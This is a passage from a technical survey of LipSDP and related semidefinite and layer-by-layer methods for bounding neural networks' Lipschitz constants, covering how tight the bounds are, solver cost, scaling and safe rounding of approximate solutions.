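This is constant for $z$ below $p$ and above $q$, and falls with slope $-10^6$ in between. The steep part affects the Lipschitz constant only if some input to the network brings $z$ into that interval. Determining which values a neuron can reach is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time method cannot be expected to settle every case.

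Restricting the inputs to a region solves some of these problems, because the neurons' slope ranges may then shrink. If the identity network receives only inputs between 1 and 5, the first neuron always has slope 1 and the second always has slope 0, so the bound drops to the correct value of 1. For inputs between $-1$ and 1, both neurons keep the full range $[0, 1]$ and the bound stays at 2. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) narrows the slope ranges in this way for a network that predicts the state of a power grid. It also adapts the program to bound the network's response to only the inputs affected by a given contingency, such as the failure of a grid component. According to Kuang and colleagues, an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler reduces some of these problems for the global constant by wrapping an exponential-time algorithm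 around the semidefinite program.

### The "naive lower bound"

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues judged the accuracy of LipSDP using the naive lower bound $\|W^\ell W^{\ell-1} \cdots W^0\|_2$, which is the constant of the same network with every activation slope equal to 1. They concluded from their experiments that the true constants of their digit classifiers were "very close to the naive lower bound" and that LipSDP's bounds almost coincided with them.

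This number is the value for one particular slope pattern, so it can't exceed $L_{\text{slope}}$ and is therefore a lower bound on LipSDP's result. However, it can exceed the true constant. For the identity network it is $1 \cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot(-1) = 2$, twice the true constant, and for the stacked version it is $2^\ell$. With five hidden layers, LipSDP's bound and this naive lower bound are both 32, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that LipSDP's bound is exact.

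The name is accurate when some input puts every neuron at slope 1. This happens in the earlier example with only positive weights, and at $x = 0$ in a tanh network without biases. A trained ReLU network may not have such an input, because the input would have to activate all the hidden neurons at once.

$L_{\text{slope}}$ lies between the naive lower bound and LipSDP-Neuron, so if those two are close, LipSDP-Neuron is also close to $L_{\text{slope}}$ and the relaxation has added little to the bound. This is useful evidence for networks with several hidden layers, where no theorem limits how much the relaxation can add. It does not show how much the bound exceeds the true constant because of the biases.

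### Comparisons with other bounds

The 2019 experiments also compared LipSDP with two earlier methods, on digit classifiers with five hidden layers and a test accuracy above 97%. CPLip, by Combettes and Pesquet, treats the activations as averaged operators (a class of maps that never enlarge distances) and takes time exponential in the number of layers. SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix and searches for the activation slopes that best align neighboring layers. Its greedy search can miss the maximum, so the result may be too low to be a valid bound. Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both. Since LipSDP-Neuron's bounds are always valid, the smaller values are real improvements, even over SeqLip.

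The product of the layers' norms is an extremely loose bound for very deep networks. Fazlyab and colleagues drew the weights of a 100-layer network from a normal distribution, split the network into pieces of six layers, bounded each piece with LipSDP and multiplied the results. Kuang and colleagues report that the product bound in this experiment was loose by a factor of more than $10^{20}$, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 per layer. The LipSDP bound is also looser here than a single program for the whole network would give, because multiplying the pieces' bounds ignores the directions of the signals passing between them. The experiment shows that LipSDP gives a far tighter bound than multiplying norms, but it doesn't show how close that bound is to the true constant.

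Some of the 2019 experiments use LipSDP to compare networks. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had lower bounds than normally trained ones, and leaky ReLU networks had higher bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape. These are differences between upper bounds, though Fazlyab and colleagues describe them as differences in the Lipschitz constants. Part of a difference could come from one bound being looser than the other.

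Kuang and colleagues tested how much of LipSDP's advantage requires a semidefinite program. They used a ReLU digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to at least 97% test accuracy, and compared the product bound, the product bound after rescaling the neurons, and ECLipsE, a fast approximation to LipSDP.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
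| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

A standard optimizer found the rescaling by adjusting one positive factor per neuron. Kuang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the semidefinite program's advantage comes from scaling alone, which LipSDP-Neuron handles automatically. Rescaling achieves 54% of the reduction from 26.78 to 17.88, but the share is 49% when measured by ratios, which seem more natural for a quantity that multiplies through the layers.

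Kuang and colleagues did not run LipSDP on this network because they expected it to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Its bound could only be lower than 17.88, which would further reduce the share due to scaling. The reduction would probably be small, because *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes ECLipsE's bounds as almost equal in tightness to LipSDP's in practice. Kuang and colleagues add that the gap between the rescaled product bound and the semidefinite methods nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, but they give no figures. They also give no lower bound for the network in the table, so its true constant could be well below all three numbers.

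### Networks trained under a bound

Many users set a limit before training, say 10, and train a network whose bound stays below it. The certificate is still 10 if the bound is loose, but the network's true constant is forced to stay lower, so the network may fit the data worse than one with a true constant of 10 could.

Wang and Manchester measured how close the bound comes to the true constant for networks built from their Sandwich layers, a parameterization that covers exactly the networks that satisfy the LipSDP inequality. They trained the networks to fit a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between 0 and 1. The best approximation under a Lipschitz limit has the steepest permitted slope at each jump, so training pushes the network's slope toward that limit. The table gives the steepest slope that a search found in each trained network, as a percentage of the certified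 bound.

| Layer type | Limit 1 | Limit 5 | Limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 99.9 | 99.3 | 94.0 |
| SLL | 99.9 | 90.5 | 67.9 |
| AOL | 77.2 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| Orthogonal | 74.1 | 72.8 | 64.5 |

Orthogonal and AOL (almost-orthogonal) layers keep the norm of every weight matrix at or below 1 and rely on the product of these norms to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. SLL layers are residual layers that each satisfy a small semidefinite condition. In the orthogonal, AOL and Sandwich networks with a Lipschitz limit of 1, every layer was within 1% of its own bound, so the gap between the bound and the true constant in the orthogonal and AOL networks comes from how the layers combine. In the Sandwich network, the product of the spectral norms was 65.9, although the LipSDP inequality certifies an upper bound of 1 and the search found a slope of 0.999.

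LipSDP's bound is therefore nearly exact for this network, even with the biases taken into account. This is plausibly because training adjusts the biases along with the weights. When a network needs a steep slope somewhere, training can favor biases that make the worst slope pattern occur there. In the cancelling networks above, by contrast, most of the slope that the weights allow goes unused.

The advantage carried over to image classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wang and Manchester's largest Sandwich model classified 57.5% of the test images correctly, and 48.5% under the weakest of three levels of adversarial attack. The largest orthogonal model, which was the same size, reached 52.2% and 42.5%. The largest SLL model reached 54.8% and 44.0% with more than twice as many parameters. Sandwich layers also outperformed all three alternatives on Tiny-ImageNet,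 which has more classes and larger images. Results were more mixed for certified accuracy, the share of test images with a proof that no perturbation of a given size changes the correct answer. On CIFAR-100, a very large SLL model certified 36.5% at the smallest perturbation size, while the Sandwich model, with about a ninth of the parameters, certified 35.3%.

Kuang and colleagues instead argue for keeping the product bound and letting training make it tight. They support this with a theorem about networks without activation functions. If a chain of square matrices must multiply to the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the product of their norms is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Minimizing the product bound while keeping the function fixed therefore makes it equal the true constant. They expect something similar in large nonlinear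 networks, which can usually compute nearly the same function in many ways.

The theorem does not fully carry over to ReLU networks. Any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs that computes $f(x) = x$ on the whole line needs neurons with a total slope of 1 for large positive $x$ and other neurons with a total slope of 1 for large negative $x$. With all of these neurons on, the slopes add up to 2, so no choice of weights brings the product bound or LipSDP's bound below 2. But training uses only a limited range of inputs. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10) - 10$ computes $x$ for every input above $-10$ and has a product bound of 1. A penalty on the product bound therefore favors networks like this one over networks that compute $x$ everywhere.

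In their experiments, Kuang and colleagues add the product bound to the training loss, raising its weight when the bound is above the limit and lowering it when the bound is below. They also use a new activation that maps each value $x$ to the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$. This activation has no flat regions where neurons can die, and the addition formulas for sine and cosine make separate biases unnecessary, so it removes two of the sources of looseness described above.

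They trained digit classifiers under ten limits from 10 to 100 and compared the training losses. The new activation with the product bound had the lowest loss at the seven loosest limits, and at 100 the loss of Sandwich layers was 2.5 times as large. At the three tightest limits, CPL layers, a special case of SLL, had the lowest loss. With ordinary ReLUs, the penalized product bound beat Sandwich layers only at the three loosest limits, and at the tightest its loss was 7.5 times as large as theirs. Most of the success therefore depends on the new activation. Test accuracy varied little, from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and limits.

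LipSDP-Neuron never exceeds the product bound, so every ReLU network whose product bound is within the limit also satisfies the LipSDP inequality. By Wang and Manchester's theorem, Sandwich layers of the same sizes can also represent that network. The ReLU version's lower loss at the three limits where it won therefore does not show that its bound was tighter. The likely cause is the training process, not the set of networks that Sandwich layers can represent.

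A second experiment, on autoencoders, gave similar results. These networks compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it, and here their Lipschitz constant was at most 1 in a norm chosen during training. The new activation gave the smallest reconstruction error at all five sizes tested, 12 to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The ReLU version with the penalized product bound beat Sandwich layers at every size, though only slightly at one of them. It tied with the SLL and CPL layers, which also rest on semidefinite conditions, at the smallest size and did worse than both at the other four.

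## What the program costs to solve

The LipSDP matrix $M$ has $N = n_0 + n$ rows, one for each of the $n_0$ network inputs and $n$ hidden neurons. The program has $n + 1$ unknowns in LipSDP-Neuron and $\ell + 1$ in LipSDP-Layer. A standard solver takes seconds for a few hundred neurons and minutes for a few thousand. At tens of thousands, an ordinary computer runs out of memory.

### What an interior-point solver does

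General-purpose solvers such as MOSEK, which most LipSDP experiments use, follow an interior-point method. In its simplest form, the method minimizes

$$\rho - \mu\left[\log\det\big(-M(\rho, T)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log t_i\right]$$

for a sequence of ever smaller positive numbers $\mu$. The logarithms fall to minus infinity as $M$ approaches the edge of the permitted region or a weight approaches zero, so they keep the search strictly inside. As $\mu$ shrinks, the minimizer moves towards the solution of the original program.

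Each step is a Newton step, in which the solver factorizes and inverts $M$, uses the inverse to set up a linear system with one equation per unknown, and solves that system. Factorizing and inverting $M$ takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$, and solving the system takes a number proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. A few dozen steps usually suffice, so doubling both the inputs and the neurons multiplies the time by about eight and the memory by about four. This growth is polynomial, although *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* describes it as exponential in the network's depth.

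Take an MNIST classifier with 784 input pixels and one hidden layer of 256 neurons. $M$ has 1,040 rows and 541,320 distinct entries, while LipSDP-Neuron has 257 unknowns and LipSDP-Layer has 2. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant*, solved LipSDP-Neuron for one class score of such a network in 55 seconds. (They give the layer's width as 128, but their parameter count and matrix size both imply 256.)

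Three quarters of the rows of $M$ in this example correspond to input pixels, and most of these are unnecessary. The first weight matrix factors as $W^0 = RQ^\top$, where $R$ is 256-by-256 and $Q$ has 256 orthonormal columns. Input changes orthogonal to those columns don't affect the neurons, so replacing $W^0$ with $R$ leaves the bound unchanged. $M$ then has 512 rows, and inverting it takes about an eighth as much computation.

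Solve time also depends on how the software passes the problem to the solver. If the software introduces a new matrix variable equal to $-M$, each distinct entry adds an equation, and the Newton system can grow from 257 equations to more than half a million. This may be why Xue and colleagues found the dual form of LipSDP almost always much faster to solve than the primal.

### The 2019 timings

Fazlyab and colleagues ran MATLAB, the modelling tool CVX and MOSEK on a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. For networks with one hidden layer, they report these times in seconds:

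| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.91 | 17.88 |
| 1,500 | 82.12 | 58.61 |
| 2,000 | 200.88 | 146.09 |
| 2,500 | 376.07 | 245.94 |
| 3,000 | 734.63 | 473.25 |

Doubling the number of neurons from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the solve time by 8.9 for LipSDP-Neuron and 8.1 for LipSDP-Layer, which is close to cubic growth. At 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer had 2 unknowns instead of 3,001 but took almost two thirds as long as LipSDP-Neuron. It saves work only on the linear system, because $M$ has the same size in both variants.

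The largest network in the 2019 paper had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and about 4 with LipSDP-Layer. For all 50,000 neurons at once, a single dense copy of $M$ would take 20 GB, more than the machine's memory.

### What splitting loses

The result is valid for the same reason as the product bound. The pieces are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel, and the total work grows linearly with the number of pieces.

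Cutting the network into pieces loosens the bound because the calculation keeps only the size of a change passing from one piece to the next and ignores its direction. Cutting after every layer gives the ordinary product bound.

In the example that comes with Fazlyab and colleagues' code, LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 36.482 for the whole network and 37.668 after splitting it into two-layer pieces. The split bound is 3.3% higher, but still below the 39.839 that LipSDP-Layer gives for the whole network. This example is favorable to splitting because all its weights are positive. Each piece therefore stretches most along a direction with only positive entries, and these directions roughly agree at the cut. They need not agree when the weights have both signs.

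Small losses also compound. Splitting a 500-layer network into five-layer pieces takes 99 cuts, and a loss of 3.3% at each would make the final bound about 24 times too large.

### Using the block-tridiagonal structure

Because $M$ is block-tridiagonal, most of it is zero in a deep network. Three lines of work use this pattern without cutting the network.

Chordal decomposition replaces the large matrix inequality with smaller ones that together are equivalent to it. For two hidden layers and slopes in $[0, 1]$, $M \preceq 0$ holds exactly when some symmetric matrix $S$ satisfies

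$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho I & -W^{0\top}T_1 \\ -T_1W^0 & S \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2T_1 - S & -W^{1\top}T_2 \\ -T_2W^1 & 2T_2 - W^{2\top}W^2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The matrix $S$ divides the middle block $2T_1$ between the two inequalities, and the solver searches for it along with the multipliers. Xue and colleagues prove that the decomposed program has the same minimum as the original at any depth. They tested it on random networks of up to 50 layers with 50 neurons each. At 50 layers, the decomposition replaces one matrix of about 2,450 rows with a chain of matrices of at most 100 rows each. The decomposed program was much faster to solve from about 20 layers on, but below 10 layers the overhead of the extra constraints can outweigh the gain. The speed-up also holds for $\tau = 0$, the sound case.

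Wang and colleagues' method, EP-LipSDP, turns the matrix inequality into a penalty. It minimizes

$$\zeta + c\,\max\big(0,\ \lambda_{\max}(C)\big),$$

where $C$ is a slightly enlarged LipSDP matrix, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, and half the minimum is the Lipschitz bound. Such a penalty gives the right answer only if $c$ is large enough. To find a sufficient value, Wang and colleagues add redundant constraints that limit how far each neuron's output can change. Their implementation, LipDiff, then uses gradient steps in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A full eigenvalue decomposition would still have cubic cost, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* points out. LipDiff therefore approximates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which only multiplies the sparse matrix by vectors. It starts from multipliers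 that reproduce the product bound, so a user can stop early and still have an improvement on it.

| Network | Rows | Product bound | LipSDP (MOSEK) | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 in 55 s | 4.90 in 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 in 179 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 in 46 min |

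LipDiff needs a good starting point. From random multipliers, it only brought the bound for the CIFAR-10 network down to 1,732. LipDiff ran on a GPU and MOSEK on a CPU, so their times are not directly comparable. The memory failure at 4,021 rows is surprising, because the server had 528 GB and Fazlyab and colleagues had handled 3,000 hidden neurons with 16 GB. One copy of the matrix takes only 129 MB, so the failure may have been caused by how the software set up the problem.

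The layer-by-layer methods choose the multipliers in order, from the first layer to the last. With $\Lambda_k = T_k/\rho$ and slopes in $[0, 1]$, eliminating the blocks of $M$ one at a time gives

$$X_0 = I, \qquad X_k = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_k W^{k-1}X_{k-1}^{-1}W^{k-1\top}\Lambda_k, \qquad \rho = \big\|W^\ell X_\ell^{-1} W^{\ell\top}\big\|_2 .$$

The bound $\sqrt\rho$ holds for any positive diagonal matrices $\Lambda_k$ that keep every $X_k$ positive definite. ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani, finds each $\Lambda_k$ with a small semidefinite program that accounts for only the next layer. This program maximizes the number $c$ for which $X_k - c\,W^{k\top}W^k$ stays positive semidefinite. With one hidden layer, this is the same as LipSDP-Neuron. With more layers, the bound can be looser, because the early choices of $\Lambda_k$ don't account for most of the later layers. The running time grows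 linearly with depth, and memory use does not grow.

Closed-form variants avoid semidefinite programs altogether. ECLipsE-Fast sets

$$\Lambda_k = \frac{c_k}{\|W^{k-1}X_{k-1}^{-1}W^{k-1\top}\|_2}\,I$$

with $c_k = 1$. Syed and Hu show that any $c_k$ strictly between 0 and 2 is valid, and that 1 is not the best choice in general because it ignores the next layer. The two-neuron network with $W^0 = (-1, -1)^\top$ and $W^1 = (-1, 1)$ shows how much this can matter. Here the formula gives $\rho = 2/c_1$, so ECLipsE-Fast returns $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, while $c_1 = 1.9$ gives 1.03 and values closer to 2 approach LipSDP's bound of 1. Syed and Hu also derive formulas that replace the spectral norm with sums of absolute values along each row, which are cheaper to compute and give each neuron its own weight. Nobody can tell in advance which formula will be tightest for a given network, but all of them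 are valid, so a user can run several and keep the smallest result.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* extends the layer-by-layer approach to arbitrary slope ranges and narrows those ranges for a chosen input region as it moves through the network. Its tests on large random networks used 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, with a one-hour limit. LipSDP exceeded the limit when the networks were not split. When they were split into ten-layer pieces, LipSDP-Neuron with three parallel workers took roughly as long as the most accurate new variant took on one core without splitting. In one 40-layer network, the new bound was more than $10^7$ times smaller than the LipSDP bound, but it covered only a ball of radius 1 on which the network was nearly flat, while the LipSDP bound covered all inputs.

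### How far the methods reach in 2026

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* compares most of these methods on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The networks have 50 neurons per layer and sit inside a feedback loop, so the full program contains the LipSDP inequality plus a few rows for the rest of the loop. That program and its chordal version worked at 60 layers but ran out of memory at 80. EP-LipSDP and ECLipsE still worked at 100 layers. At 5,000 layers (250,000 neurons), the closed-form methods finished within an hour, but EP-LipSDP ran out of memory and ECLipsE did not finish in that time.

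| Method | Bound compared with LipSDP-Neuron | Largest cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron, whole network | the same | 3,000 neurons in one layer, 12 min; 60 layers of 50 in a feedback loop |
| LipSDP-Neuron, split | equal or looser | 500 layers of 100, 12 min |
| Chordal decomposition | the same | 60 layers of 50 in a feedback loop |
| EP-LipSDP (LipDiff) | the same if it converges fully | CIFAR-10 network with 22,529 rows, 46 min |
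| ECLipsE | equal or looser, usually slightly | 100 layers of 50 in a feedback loop |
| Closed-form variants | equal or looser | 5,000 layers of 50, under an hour |

Faster methods are less accurate. When the 2026 comparison used each method's Lipschitz bound in a small-gain test, the resulting bound on the loop's sensitivity at 100 layers was 7.35 with EP-LipSDP, 7.67 with ECLipsE and between 9.47 and 14.74 with the closed-form methods. But EP-LipSDP's result depends heavily on how the user runs it. In the tests in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, LipDiff was the loosest method on small networks, and its results on large ones exceeded even the product bound. A run that starts from the product bound and keeps the best value found should not exceed it, so the two sets of tests probably used different settings.

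All the very deep networks in these tests have random weights and narrow layers. The largest trained network is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Wang and colleagues had to split it into parts to compute a bound, which they report is 73% below the product of norms. In 2025, Syed and Hu still described scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open question.

### Getting a safe bound from an approximate solution

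A solver stops when its answer satisfies the constraints to within a tolerance, which Xue and colleagues set to $10^{-6}$. The returned $\rho$ and $T$ may therefore violate $M \preceq 0$ slightly, in which case $\sqrt\rho$ is not a proven bound. For the two-neuron network, a solver could return $T = I$ and $\rho = 1 - 10^{-6}$, making the reported bound slightly less than the true constant of 1.

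One repair is to measure the violation and add it back. First set any negative weights in $T$ to zero. Then compute the largest eigenvalue $\delta$ of $M(\rho, T)$. If $\delta \le 0$, the bound is already valid. If $\delta$ is positive, the usual proof gives

$$\|\Delta f\|^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + \delta\left(\|\Delta x\|^2 + \|\Delta x^1\|^2 + \dots + \|\Delta x^\ell\|^2\right).$$

For slopes in $[0, 1]$, the increment at layer $k$ is at most $p_k = \|W^{k-1}\|_2\cdots\|W^0\|_2$ times as long as $\Delta x$. A safe value is therefore

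$$\rho_{\text{safe}} = \rho + \delta\left(1 + p_1^2 + \dots + p_\ell^2\right).$$

In the example, $\delta$ is about $0.67 \cdot 10^{-6}$ and $p_1^2 = 2$, so $\rho_{\text{safe}}$ is about $1 + 10^{-6}$. This works well for shallow networks, but in deep ones the $p_k$ can be very large. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* includes a 30-layer network whose product bound is about $3 \cdot 10^{10}$. With a $p_k$ of that size, a violation of $10^{-6}$ would add about $10^{15}$ to $\rho$.

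For deep networks it is better to keep the multipliers and discard the solver's $\rho$. One can substitute $\Lambda_k = T_k/\rho$ into the layer-by-layer formulas above, check that every $X_k$ is positive definite, and compute a new $\rho$ from the last one. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this is the smallest $\rho$ those $\Lambda_k$ can certify. The check can fail narrowly because an optimal solution often lies exactly on the boundary. For the two-neuron network, $\Lambda_1 = I$ makes $X_1$ singular. Shrinking the multipliers slightly fixes this, and $\Lambda_1 = 0.99\,I$ gives a valid bound of 1.005. In a deeper network, the multipliers for later layers need to shrink more, for instance by a factor of $0.99^k$ at layer $k$.

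*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* includes a similar safeguard. After solving each small program, its algorithm checks whether the solver's answer satisfies the matrix inequality. If it doesn't, the algorithm uses a simpler variant for that layer, with the closed-form solution as the last resort. It also caps the size of the multipliers, because very large entries next to small ones make the arithmetic unreliable. For a similar reason, Xue and colleagues rescale the weights before solving.

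The recomputation also has rounding errors, but if the matrices are well-conditioned, these are much smaller than a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, and a small margin can cover them. In the closed-form methods, only the final norm must not be underestimated. If power iteration underestimates an intermediate norm, the effect is the same as choosing $c_k$ slightly above 1, which is valid up to 2.

None of these papers measures how much solver tolerance changes a LipSDP bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* says only that finite precision occasionally keeps solvers from reaching a true optimum. Murray's false certificates came from rounding in the network itself, which is a separate source of error.
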